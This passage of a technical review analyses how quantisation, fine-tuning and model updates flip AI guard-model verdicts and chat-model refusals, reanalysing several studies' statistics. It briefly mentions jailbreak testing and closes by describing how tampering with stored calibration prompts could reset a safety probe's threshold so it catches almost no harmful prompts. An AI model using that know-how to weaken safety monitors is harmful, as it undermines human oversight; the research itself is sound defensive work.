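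The noise model treats errors as equally likely to go in either direction. According to Blagojevich and Sunderland's summary, Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, find a more systematic effect, in which quantisation shrinks margins roughly in proportion to their size. The fitted shrinkage reportedly predicts flip rates across 16 models with a median error of 1.0 percentage point, which is small for a model with 12% churn but as large as the churn itself for a model with 1%.

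Blagojevich and Sunderland say the shrinkage account predicts their results by confidence. The noise account also predicts that flips concentrate at low confidence, so those results don't show which account is right. A plot of each item's new log-odds against its old log-odds could distinguish the two. Pure noise scatters the points around a line with a slope of 1. Shrinkage makes the slope less than 1, so the most confident scores shrink the most.

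Shrinkage cannot be the whole explanation for flips between a model's two leading options. Multiplying a lead by 0.9 makes it smaller but never reverses it, so some noise or shift has to do the rest. The accounts can be combined by writing

new log-odds = c × old log-odds + b + noise,

where c is less than 1 if scores shrink and b is a shift that affects every score equally. With c = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5, a message with a margin of two noise units has only 1.8 left, and its chance of flipping rises from 2.3% to 3.6%.

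The evidence for shrinkage is mixed.

- *HiFA4* (2026) found that rounding part of a language model's computation to 4 bits narrowed the lead of the first choice over the second on two benchmarks, even for questions that every version answered correctly. Noise can also do this when there are several options, because the new runner-up is whichever rival gained most.
- Blagojevich and Sunderland found that 4-bit builds moved ratings towards the middle of the scale, as shrinkage would, but by at most 0.13 of a scale point.
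- In Shewale and colleagues' smallest reward model, simple 4-bit rounding shrank margins by about 41%. Yet allowing for shrinkage and a shift improved the prediction of flips in only 17 of 30 settings.
- Khan and Tiwari tested the account on Laya and found that margins shifted by a roughly constant amount instead of shrinking in proportion. A straight line predicted the churn from rounding to within 1.1 points, but was off by up to 9 points for other kinds of compression, such as deleting layers.

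Quantisation can shrink margins substantially without making the combined formula a better predictor, because Shewale and colleagues' measure of σ already counts shrinkage as noise. For example, suppose margins have a standard deviation of 4, shrink by 40% and receive further noise with a standard deviation of 1.5. The measured σ is then √(1.6² + 1.5²) = 2.19. For a margin of 2, the noise formula gives an 18% chance of a flip and the combined formula gives 21%. Modelling shrinkage separately therefore makes little difference to the predicted number of flips in this case, but shrinkage can determine their direction.

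### When flips lean one way

The predictions in this part are derived from the noise and shrinkage accounts. They are not measured results.

Symmetric noise flips more verdicts on whichever side of the threshold has more messages close to it. Suppose 300 messages lie within one noise unit below the threshold and 100 lie within one unit above it, evenly spread. On average, 31.6% of each group flips, so about 95 verdicts change to unsafe and 32 change to safe. Most deployed guards receive far more harmless messages than harmful ones, so they probably have more messages just below the threshold than just above it, and noise alone would make them stricter.

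Harmful messages usually score on the unsafe side of the threshold, so noise creates more misses than it corrects. Among harmless messages, it creates more false alarms than it corrects. Noise alone therefore tends to raise both error rates. The modified guard in the running example has more misses but fewer false alarms, which suggests that its scores fell overall.

If quantisation lowers every score by the same amount, messages just above the threshold flip to safe and none flip to unsafe, wherever the threshold is set. Adding noise produces some flips in the other direction. If the noise is normally distributed and the shift is half its standard deviation, a message half a standard deviation above the threshold has a 50% chance of flipping, and one the same distance below has a 16% chance. Without the shift, both would have a 31% chance.

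The effect of shrinkage depends on the threshold. Suppose quantisation reduces all log-odds by a tenth, with no shift or noise.

- At a threshold of 0.5, nothing flips, because positive log-odds stay positive and negative log-odds stay negative.
- At 0.8, the threshold is 1.386 in log-odds. A message at 1.5 falls to 1.35 and flips toward safe, as does every message that originally scored between 0.8 and about 0.82.
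- At 0.2, the threshold is −1.386. A message at −1.5 rises to −1.35 and flips toward unsafe, as does every message that originally scored between about 0.18 and 0.2.

| Change in scores | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric noise | Out of the more crowded side | Out of the more crowded side | Out of the more crowded side |
| Constant fall | Toward safe | Toward safe | Toward safe |
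| Shrinkage toward a tie | Toward unsafe | No flips | Toward safe |

The same quantised guard could therefore become stricter for one customer and more lenient for another if they use different thresholds. Shrinkage would produce false alarms at very low thresholds, which suit guards against severe harms. For example, if a miss is as bad as 111 false alarms, the best threshold is about 0.9%. Shrinking log-odds by a tenth would then newly flag every message that originally scored between about 0.5% and 0.9%. Many harmless messages might score in that range.

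Resetting the threshold can undo a shift or shrinkage, but not noise. If the old threshold is t in log-odds, the new one should be c × t + b. In the example with a threshold of 0.8, the new threshold is 0.9 × 1.386 = 1.248 in log-odds, or a probability of 0.777.

A team would still have to measure the direction on its own model and traffic. Shewale and colleagues asked reward models to pick the correct solution to maths problems from among persuasive wrong ones. Quantising to NF4 made one family of models worse at this, changing 73 choices from right to wrong and 35 from wrong to right. It made the other family better, changing 13 from right to wrong and 41 from wrong to right. The average shift in margins on the general benchmark was negative in every setting, so it could not have shown which family would improve.

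## What has quantisation done to safety verdicts?

Noise and shrinkage can move verdicts either way, so only measurements can show which way quantisation shifts a particular guard model's verdicts. Researchers have published very few such measurements. Most of the evidence comes from chat models, where studies usually test whether a quantised copy still refuses the harmful requests that the original refused.

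### Quantised guard models

A brief search found no study that quantises a guard model and counts how many of its verdicts flip in each direction, and only one that sets out to compare the same guard with and without quantisation. *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026) tests models against a list of security risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Llama Guard 3 8B detected 33% of the attacks, and an 8-bit version detected 28%. The paper concludes that quantisation seems a poor strategy for security.

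The difference is too small to support that conclusion. Dividing the total running time by the time per test gives 100 tests, so the 8-bit guard caught five fewer attacks. If those five were the only flips, the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.0625. Any further flips must come in pairs, one in each direction, which raises p, so the difference can't be significant at the 0.05 level.

The memory figures also cast doubt on the comparison. Eight billion weights take about 16 GB at 16 bits each, but the paper reports 4.89 GB for its full-precision guard, which may have been a 4-bit copy. The results table omits false-alarm rates, so a reader can't tell whether the 8-bit guard became more lenient in general or worse at recognising attacks. Meta's figures for Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 don't isolate the effect of quantisation, because that model was also pruned and trained separately.

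### Refusals lost and gained

A chat model's refusal is a behaviour, not a classifier's verdict. The model writes a reply, and a person or another program then has to decide whether it is a refusal. Some replies begin with a warning and then do what the user asked.

The same counting method still applies. If refusing corresponds to "unsafe", a harmful request that only the original model refuses resembles a new miss, and a harmless request that only the quantised copy refuses resembles a new false alarm. The rates may be quite different in a guard.

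Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined whether developers can skip safety tests when a quantised model still writes well. The study covered 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. Kadadekar measured quality mainly by how closely a model's text matched reference answers, and flagged a combination if quality fell by no more than 2 points while refusals fell by at least 10. Nine combinations met this rule, and a tenth missed it because quality fell by 2.1 points.

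Refusals fell by 11 to 68 points in these ten combinations. The largest fall was in Llama 3.2 1B quantised with GPTQ, even though its quality score rose by 8.5 points. Seven of the ten used GPTQ or AWQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights. Kadadekar tested only 11 combinations that used either method. None of the llama.cpp formats with 4 or more bits met the rule.

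These results are good evidence that a quality score can't replace a safety test. They provide little information about how often quantisation lowers refusal, because the rule detects only falls. A net fall also doesn't show how many refusals the quantised model gained.

*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported flips and lost refusals separately. The study tested models small enough for devices such as phones and vehicles, giving each the same 100 harmful prompts before and after compression. For Mistral 7B in the 4-bit format NF4, 18% of decisions flipped and 9% changed from refusal to compliance. If both figures are shares of the 100 prompts, the other 9% must have changed from compliance to refusal. The last column below applies this subtraction to all six models.

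| Model in NF4 | Flips | Refusals lost | Refusals gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21 | 5 | 16 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 22 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 80 | 34 | 46 |

Li and colleagues conclude that compression systematically degrades a model's safeguards, but their figures for 4-bit quantisation don't show this. The 4-bit copies refused slightly more harmful prompts overall than the originals did, with 46 refusals gained and 34 lost, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only Llama 3.2 1B shifted clearly in one direction, toward refusal (p = 0.027, before any correction for testing six models). If Li and colleagues calculated lost refusals as a share of only the prompts that the original refused, then fewer than 34 were lost and the shift toward refusal was stronger.

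A count of lost refusals needs a count of gained refusals beside it, because random flips that cancel out would still produce some lost refusals.

### How automated scoring of refusals goes wrong

Some of the gained refusals may not be real. Li and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of nine words or phrases. The list included "I cannot" and "sorry", but also "illegal", "dangerous" and "harmful". A reply that explained how to commit a crime and added that it was illegal would therefore count as a refusal.

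Phrase lists also miss real refusals. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* describes a model that sometimes wrote "I can not" instead of "I cannot", so the detector had to remove spaces before comparing the text. The paper's main experiments instead classify refusals with WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard model.

As with a guard's parser, scoring errors can reverse the direction of the measured change only if they affect the two models differently, for example if quantisation changes how a model words its refusals. Suppose the original refuses 60% of harmful requests and the quantised copy refuses 62%. The refusal detector never labels compliance as refusal, but it detects 95% of the original's refusals and only 85% of the copy's. The measured refusal rates are then 57% for the original and 52.7% for the copy, so the copy appears to refuse less often when it actually refuses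 more.

| | Original | Quantised copy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True refusal rate | 60.0% | 62.0% | +2.0 points |
| Measured, if the detector recognises 85% of refusals from both | 51.0% | 52.7% | +1.7 points |
| Measured, if it recognises 95% and 85% | 57.0% | 52.7% | −4.3 points |

In the last row, a small rise in refusals is measured as a larger fall. If the true rate had stayed at 60%, the detector would still have shown a fall of 6 points. Abbas and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues in which something similar seems to have happened. After a chat model's stored intermediate results were compressed, phrase matching found fewer refusals but a classifier did not.

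Changes in refusal wording are common enough to affect measured refusal rates. In Kadadekar's data, the models that lost the most refusals also began their remaining refusals in more varied ways (correlation −0.78). A phrase matcher is more likely to miss such refusals. For one 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B, the refusal rates from phrase matching and from an AI judge differed by 65 percentage points.

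The falls of 11 to 68 points that Kadadekar reports seem to have been measured by phrase matching. The largest fall listed for GPTQ is 68.2 points, but the largest change the AI judge recorded for any GPTQ model is 51.4. The list also includes a 3-bit model whose refusals fell by 13.6 points, while the judge recorded no change above 8.2 points for any model in that format, so by its count that model would not have met the 10-point rule. Kadadekar reports that using a second AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, changed none of the ten classifications. The first judge's figures for AWQ and GPTQ are still very large, so wording alone probably doesn't explain the worst cases, but the marginal ones are worth checking.

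Abbas and colleagues used human labels to estimate how much of a measured fall in refusals was real. They gave 520 harmful instructions to eight small chat models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, before and after quantisation to NF4. They counted refusals with a corrected phrase detector that handled curly apostrophes and long preambles, and the refusal rate fell 4.7 points, from 58.0% to 53.3%.

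They then sorted all the replies into four groups, according to whether the detector found a refusal and whether Llama Guard found harm. Two people labelled 100 replies without knowing which model or precision had produced them. These labels gave an estimate of how many replies in each group were really refusals and how many gave harmful help. Multiplying these shares by the size of each group, separately for the original and quantised models, gave corrected rates. The 4.7-point fall divides as follows:

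- About 2.6 points became harmful compliance.
- About 1.0 point became replies that neither refused nor gave harmful help.
- About 1.1 points were detector errors, since people would still have called those replies refusals.

The corrected fall in refusals is therefore 3.6 points, and the rise in harmful compliance is 2.6 points (95% interval 1.7 to 3.5). Using WildGuard instead of Llama Guard to form the groups gives a rise of 3.0 points.

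The interval is narrower than the evidence justifies, because it assumes that people would label the same share of replies harmful within each group for original and quantised models. If that share were 2.6 points lower after quantisation, the rise would disappear. The labelled replies can't rule this out, because they put the difference anywhere from −23 to +31 points. The two labellers also agreed only moderately before they settled their differences. The direction has better support, since WildGuard and the corrected detector agreed on it in all eight models.

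Results also varied widely between the eight models. Refusals fell significantly in four and rose significantly in none. In SmolLM2 1.7B, 28.1% of decisions flipped and refusals fell by 18.5 points, so the model stopped refusing about 23.3% of the prompts and started refusing about 4.8%.

At 8 bits, refusals rose by 1.4 points on average, but individual decisions were unstable. When Abbas and colleagues changed only the order of the prompts in each batch, 35 of SmolLM2 1.7B's 520 decisions changed at 8 bits, compared with one at 16 bits. Of those 35, 15 changed in one direction and 20 in the other, so they had little effect on the measured change in refusals.

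Scoring rules can reverse results for multiple-choice questions too. Abbas and colleagues tested whether SmolLM2 1.7B could tell correct answers from invented ones. Quantisation to 4 bits raised its accuracy by 9.8 points when they scored each answer by its average probability per token, and by 0.8 points when they used the total probability. When the model had to pick a letter instead, accuracy fell by 13.6 points. This was partly because quantisation changed which position in the list the models preferred.

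A scorer also needs a category for broken outputs. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports safe, unsafe and invalid replies separately. When Gemma 7B was quantised with the SmoothQuant method, unsafe replies fell from 6.9% to zero, but safe replies also fell to zero because 99.8% of the output was invalid. Judged by its unsafe share alone, this version would have seemed the safest. In the other four quantised copies of Gemma, the share of safe replies changed by less than one percentage point, rising in three and falling in one.

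### 4-bit rounding and other changes of the same size

Accurate counts of changed verdicts don't explain what determines the direction of the changes. Refusal might be fragile, so that any disturbance of the weights makes a model more compliant. Or the direction might depend on which weights rounding raises and which it lowers. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested these explanations on three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

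The experiment starts from the rounding error of each weight, which is −0.04 if 0.34 becomes 0.3. Adding all the errors to the original weights reproduces the 4-bit model almost exactly. Kaya also built models with errors of the same overall size but a different pattern:

- The mirror version reverses each error, so that 0.34 becomes 0.38.
- Three shuffled versions exchange the errors among nearby weights.
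- Three random versions replace the errors with normally distributed noise.

Two further versions use the real rounding errors, one at half their size and the other at twice their size. If only the size of the disturbance mattered, the shuffled and random versions would change behaviour in the same direction as real rounding.

Kaya measured compliance in two settings. In one, software wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to a harmful request, and the model continued from there. In the other, the model wrote the whole reply to a jailbreak prompt, which disguises a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. A separate AI model judged whether each reply did what the user asked.

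Quantisation had opposite effects on two of the three models. Qwen2.5 3B continued into harmful content for 18.0% of 562 requests before quantisation and 24.2% after. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts before and 34.8% after. It stopped complying with 54 prompts and started complying with 13 (p = 0.0000005). Qwen2.5 3B did not change significantly on the jailbreak prompts, nor did Llama 3.2 3B on the 562 requests. The third model, Qwen3 4B, did not change significantly on either set.

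The next table shows the change in compliance for each version, in percentage points. The shuffled and random rows are averages of three versions.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5 3B, reply already started | Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled errors | +0.6 | −4.8 |
| Random errors | +0.2 | +2.5 |
| Half the real errors | +2.7 | −5.8 |
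| Twice the real errors | +10.7 | −17.8 |

Larger doses of the real error produced larger changes in the same direction, and the mirror estimates had the opposite sign. The six shuffled and random versions together averaged close to zero for each model. Kaya concludes that the direction depends on the specific rounding error. This is convincing for Qwen2.5 3B, but for Llama 3.2 3B the shuffled versions alone produced almost half the real effect, so any disturbance with similar values may cause part of the change. Kaya estimates that up to a third of the effect doesn't reverse with the sign of the error. Six control versions per model give only a rough idea of what other disturbances would do.

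The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Kaya labelled some of the Qwen2.5 3B replies without knowing which version had produced them, and estimated that harmful compliance rose by 19.4 points (interval 6.0 to 33.4) instead of 6.2. Much of the gap came from replies that had just begun to comply when they reached the 128-token limit.

Quality checks would have missed some of these changes. The half-error version of Llama 3.2 3B predicted ordinary text almost as well as the original but already complied with 5.8 points fewer jailbreak prompts. Examining the models' internal activity didn't help much either. Earlier research had found a direction in a chat model's activity that controls refusal, and rounding moved both models along it as expected, but it moved some versions just as far without changing their behaviour.

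Other 4-bit methods make different rounding errors and had different effects. AWQ raised Qwen2.5 3B's compliance by 4.8 points but hardly changed Llama 3.2 3B's. The llama.cpp format Q4_K_M had no significant net effect on either model's compliance, although it changed the judge's label for 15.8% and 11.5% of prompts.

### Why a model can refuse more harmless requests as well

On jailbreak prompts alone, the 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B looks safer than the original. Kaya therefore gave both versions 210 harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. The refusal rate rose from 9.5% for the original to 15.2% for the 4-bit copy, with 17 new refusals and 5 lost ones (p = 0.017). This comparison was exploratory, and the p-value is not corrected for multiple tests. On 250 plainly worded harmless requests, the refusal rate changed by only 0.4 percentage points.

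The 4-bit model probably became more sensitive to the jailbreak style without getting better at recognising harm. The log-odds of non-compliance with harmful jailbreak prompts rose by 0.43, and the log-odds of refusing harmless prompts in the same style rose by a similar amount, 0.54. Lowering a guard's threshold would have much the same effect. The comparison is only approximate because Kaya scored the two sets by different rules.

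Abbas and colleagues found that refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts don't always change together. They used WildGuard to score replies to 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a set of requests that can sound dangerous. The average refusal rate barely changed after 4-bit quantisation, from 18.6% to 19.1%, but four of the eight models had significant changes in their own rates. The column for harmful prompts below uses the corrected phrase detector.

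| Model | Change in refusals of harmful prompts (points) | Change in refusals of harmless prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | −9.8 | −7.2 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +1.0 | +22.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.4 | +5.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.8 | −15.2 |

SmolLM2 360M complied more often with both harmful and harmless prompts. Qwen2.5 0.5B refused far more harmless prompts, while its refusals of harmful ones barely changed. Qwen2.5 1.5B seems to have improved, because it kept nearly all its refusals of harmful prompts and refused far fewer harmless ones. A study that used only AdvBench, the set of harmful instructions used here, would have missed the largest changes in three of these four models.

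### Changes in bias that cancel out

Stable totals also hide changes in social bias. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, quantised ten chat models in five ways and compared the resulting 50 models with their originals on 13 datasets. Some of the datasets contain questions that cannot be answered from the given facts, such as which of two people did something wrong. The unbiased answer is that nobody can tell, and choosing a person because of their social group counts as biased.

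Quantisation changed up to 21% of responses from biased to unbiased or the reverse, even where the overall bias score did not change significantly. The 21% may be too high because it comes from conversations that Llama Guard 3 8B labelled, and in a check on some of the other datasets, only 40 to 55% of the changes in its labels were correct. On two datasets with fixed answers, which need no judge model, 13 to 14% of responses still changed.

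Of the overall scores that Hua and colleagues compared, 11.4% changed significantly after correction for multiple tests. The changes went in both directions, with no general tendency toward more or less bias. Results for particular groups changed much more. The share of biased answers about men rose by 18.6 points in one quantised model, while the share about short people fell by 14.1 points in another.

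### Why the signs differ

| Study | Outcome | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* | Attacks that Llama Guard 3 8B detected | 33% to 28% | Fewer detections, but compatible with chance |
| Kadadekar | Refusals in ten of 51 combinations | Falls of 11 to 68 points | Fewer refusals, because the rule selects falls |
| Li and colleagues | Harmful prompts, six models in NF4 | 5 to 22% flips; 2 to 10% lost refusals | Both, with slightly more refusals overall |
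| Abbas and colleagues | Harmful prompts, eight small models in NF4 | Refusals down 3.6 points; harmful compliance up 2.6 | Fewer refusals |
| Abbas and colleagues | Harmless prompts, same models | −15.2 to +22.4 points | Both |
| Kaya | Qwen2.5 3B, reply already started | Compliance up 6.2 points | More compliance |
| Kaya | Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreak prompts | Compliance down 10.3 points | Less compliance |
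| Hua and colleagues | Biased and unbiased responses, 50 quantised models | Up to 21% flips | Both, with no overall change |

Differences between models don't account for all the disagreement, because three of the studies measured refusals in the same model, Llama 3.2 1B. Abbas and colleagues found that quantising it to NF4 flipped 0.8% of decisions and lowered refusals by 0.4 points. Li and colleagues used almost the same format and the same limit on reply length, but found that 21% of decisions flipped and refusals rose by a net 11 points. The two studies used different harmful prompts and phrase lists, which probably explain most of the gap. Kadadekar found that refusals fell by 61.8 points with AWQ and 68.2 with GPTQ, but those methods round the weights differently from NF4.

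Two models quantised with the same method can change in opposite directions. Kadadekar reports that a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B refused 20.9 points less often than the original, while Kaya's GPTQ copy complied with jailbreak prompts 5.2 points less often. GPTQ is a general method, and the rounding also depends on the software, its settings and the sample text. If the direction depends on the specific rounding error, as Kaya argues, these details could be enough to reverse it. The two studies also used different prompts and scorers, so nobody can yet say which difference was responsible.

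The refusal rate before quantisation also limits how far verdicts can shift in each direction. Qwen2.5 1.5B initially refused 99.8% of the harmful instructions, so it could lose many refusals but gain almost none. The reverse is true of a model that initially refuses very little. The choice of prompts can therefore favour one direction of change before the model is quantised.

The studies agree more closely about the number of bits, generally finding larger changes at 4 bits than at 8. In Li and colleagues' tests, the six models had 43 flips at 8 bits and 80 at 4 bits. Hua and colleagues found four to six times as many significant changes in bias scores at 4 bits as at 8. Kaya found no significant change in compliance at 8 bits after correcting for multiple tests, although up to 10.1% of the judge's labels changed. Abbas and colleagues found one exception to the small effects at 8 bits, where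 SmolLM2 1.7B's refusal rate on harmful prompts rose by 10.2 points. At 4 bits, the same model's refusal rate fell by 18.5 points.

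## What do fine-tuning and version updates do to verdicts?

Quantisation leaves every weight close to its original value. Fine-tuning moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the error on the new training data, and developers may train a new version from scratch. The score changes from fine-tuning or retraining need not be small or average to zero, so verdicts can flip even on inputs that originally scored far from the threshold.

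Suppose a team fine-tunes a guard on a newly discovered kind of attack, and the score of one such message rises from 0.02 to 0.97 (from −3.9 to 3.5 in log-odds). With the quantisation noise from an earlier example (σ = 0.5 in log-odds), the message's original score was almost eight standard deviations below the threshold score of 0.5, so quantisation would practically never flip its verdict. The fine-tuning was meant to flip it, but may also flip verdicts on messages that nobody had in mind.

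### Guard models fine-tuned on harmless examples

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with answers. They wanted to imitate a company that adapts a guard to its own field, such as medicine or law. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then gave each model 20 harmful prompts and used keywords to sort the outputs into refusals, compliance, and "ambiguous" outputs that matched neither.

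| Model | Version | Refused | Complied | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | Original | 17 | 0 | 3 |
| | Fine-tuned | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| | Fine-tuned with a safety penalty | 15 | 1 | 4 |
| WildGuard | Original | 7 | 0 | 13 |
| | Fine-tuned | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| | Fine-tuned with a safety penalty | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Original | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| | Fine-tuned | 3 | 2 | 15 |
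| | Fine-tuned with a safety penalty | 5 | 2 | 13 |

Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to 0% and WildGuard's from 35% to 5%. Hossain and colleagues conclude that harmless fine-tuning can remove all of a guard's safety alignment.

Granite Guardian lost 17 refusals and gained none, which is strong evidence of a real change (exact McNemar test, p = 0.00002). The evidence for WildGuard is weaker, with p = 0.03 if it lost six refusals and gained none, but p = 0.07 if it lost seven and gained one.

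All 20 of Granite Guardian's outputs became ambiguous, so their verdicts were lost. The effect on users depends on how the surrounding software handles an unreadable output. The table doesn't show that either guard began to call harmful prompts safe.

The keywords may also be unsuitable for guards, which label messages rather than refuse them. Before any fine-tuning, 18 of Llama Guard's 20 outputs counted as ambiguous. The keywords probably didn't match the labels it writes, since a widely used guard is unlikely to have failed on so many plainly harmful prompts. Alpaca is also an odd choice for adapting a guard, because its examples teach a model to answer questions. A company would more likely use messages from its own field, labelled safe or unsafe in the guard's usual format.

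Granite Guardian's internal activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers, are a further reason for doubt. The distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts was 12.19 in the original model and 0.00 after fine-tuning. Three other measures of similarity or separation also fell to exactly zero. Hossain and colleagues interpret this as the collapse of the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. But a broken model that computes the same activations for every input would produce similar figures. The training took fewer than 200 steps, so a numerical fault seems worth ruling out.

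They tested WildGuard on a larger collection of harmful prompts, with Llama Guard judging whether each attack succeeded. The success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. Those percentages fit 36 and 67 successes on 392 prompts, a significant difference however much the two sets of successes overlap (p is at most about 0.003). This is better evidence of damage, but the test seems to measure whether WildGuard writes something harmful when asked, not whether it labels the request correctly.

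The safety penalty discourages training from changing the model's activations along the directions that best separate harmful from harmless prompts. It restored Granite Guardian's refusal rate to 75% and cut WildGuard's attack success rate to 3.6%, below the original's 9.2%. But none of these behavioural tests included harmless prompts, so the penalty may simply have made the guards stricter. Counts on harmless items would help to separate the explanations:

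- If fine-tuning destroyed Granite Guardian's output format, harmless prompts should also produce ambiguous outputs.
- If it made the guard more lenient, most outputs should be readable "safe" verdicts, and some of the original's false alarms should clear.
- If the penalty made a guard stricter, new false alarms should appear alongside the recovered catches.

### The same training data with a different seed

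One fine-tuned copy is weak evidence about what a training set does. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two chat models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on Alpaca and on Dolly, another public set of instructions. They repeated each run with five random seeds and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. With some further runs described below, they had 150 copies. They sent each copy 440 unsafe requests and had another model judge whether the copy fulfilled them.

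Fine-tuning on either dataset always raised the share of requests fulfilled, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, two copies of Llama that differed only in their seed fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests after four passes through Dolly, a gap of about 40 requests.

Results from repeated tests of a single copy, with randomly sampled replies, also varied more after fine-tuning than before. A noise floor measured only on the original model would therefore have been too low for the fine-tuned model.

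In the further runs, Fraser and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the new answers from the effect of training itself. They had Llama answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. Llama fulfilled far fewer unsafe requests after this training than the copies trained on the datasets' answers did. With the Dolly questions, it was slightly safer than the original after one pass, although this did not last. The content or format of new answers therefore seems to cause most of the loss of safety.

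These are replies from chat models, so the percentages may not carry over to guards.

### Fixed probes on updated models

A guard can be a probe instead of a separate language model. A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of another model, often the chatbot it protects. It needs little extra compute because the chatbot has already computed the activations. But if a developer updates the chatbot, the probe's input changes even though the probe itself stays the same.

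Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the underlying model with a later release or a later stage of its training, kept the probe and threshold the same, and measured how the verdicts changed. They tested 16 updates, two of them on two datasets, for 18 comparisons.

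The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons. In another, it fell to about a twentieth of its previous value, and the probe began to pass many more harmful prompts. It stayed between half and double its old value in the remaining seven. Some examples:

| Update | False-alarm rate, as a multiple of the old rate | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base model to chat model | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
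| Gemma 2 9B, base model to chat model | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, chat models | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5 7B, chat models | 1.03 | 74.3% → 69.7% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Mistral 7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The last column, AUROC, is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. It changed by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18 comparisons, so a team that checked only AUROC would have concluded that every probe still worked.

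The flips were nevertheless large and one-sided. The first update raised the false-alarm rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, so at least 14% of harmless prompts flipped toward unsafe. (The table's 17.4 is an average of ratios over many random splits of the data, so it differs from 15.12 divided by 1.01.) In the last update, at least 37% of harmful prompts flipped toward safe. Because these figures are net changes, many verdicts could have flipped even in the seven comparisons that seem stable.

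Changes in the mean and spread of the harmless prompts' scores explain most of the change in false alarms. Shire and Kim shifted and rescaled the old scores to match the new mean and spread, then counted how many crossed the threshold. They did this at several layers of each network for the nine updates of chat models and later training stages. The result was within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change in 90.5% of 63 cases, and in 77.3% of the 22 cases with a noticeable change. The calculation resembles the combined formula for quantisation without its noise term, except that an update can stretch scores as well as shrink them. It can't forecast the change because it uses scores from after the update.

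The direction of the change depends on details a team may think unimportant. The update from Llama 3 to 3.1 doubled the false-alarm rate when Shire and Kim averaged activations over the user's message, but at least halved it when they took activations from the last position in the prompt. They also reselected the layer for the last-position test, so the position may not be the only cause.

The choice of training data also affects the probe's false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the Mistral base model on Alpaca and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety training examples. After 25 training steps, the false-alarm rate at the worst-affected layer averaged 1.6% with Alpaca and 21% with the safety data, against a target of 1%. More training did not make the damage worse. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts toward what the probe treats as harmful. Each result comes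 from a single training run.

Shire and Kim decided how to divide the 18 comparisons into damaged and undamaged after seeing the scores. Eight of the ten increases in false alarms came from the first group of updates, most of which turned a base model into a chat model. In that group, they gave chat models plain text without their usual formatting, which may have contributed to the increases. A probe became much more lenient in only one comparison, so the study can't show how common that is.

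### Whether resetting the threshold helps

Shire and Kim also reset the threshold so that the probe again flagged 1% of 1,000 stored harmless prompts. In the first group's nine comparisons, this returned the false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target on average. Resetting the threshold requires no new labels, because the team already knows that the stored prompts are harmless.

Detection did not always recover. After the first Mistral update, the reset probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts on one dataset, down from 39.6% before the update, and 62.6% on the other, down from 71.3%. The update had therefore made the probe slightly worse at separating the two classes at that setting. In the other seven comparisons, detection was close to or above the old rate.

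The stored prompts need protection from tampering. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, about ten score above the threshold. If an attacker replaces ten stored prompts with harmful ones that score very high, those become the ten above the new threshold, which is then higher than every harmless prompt's score. In this test, the probe then caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts.

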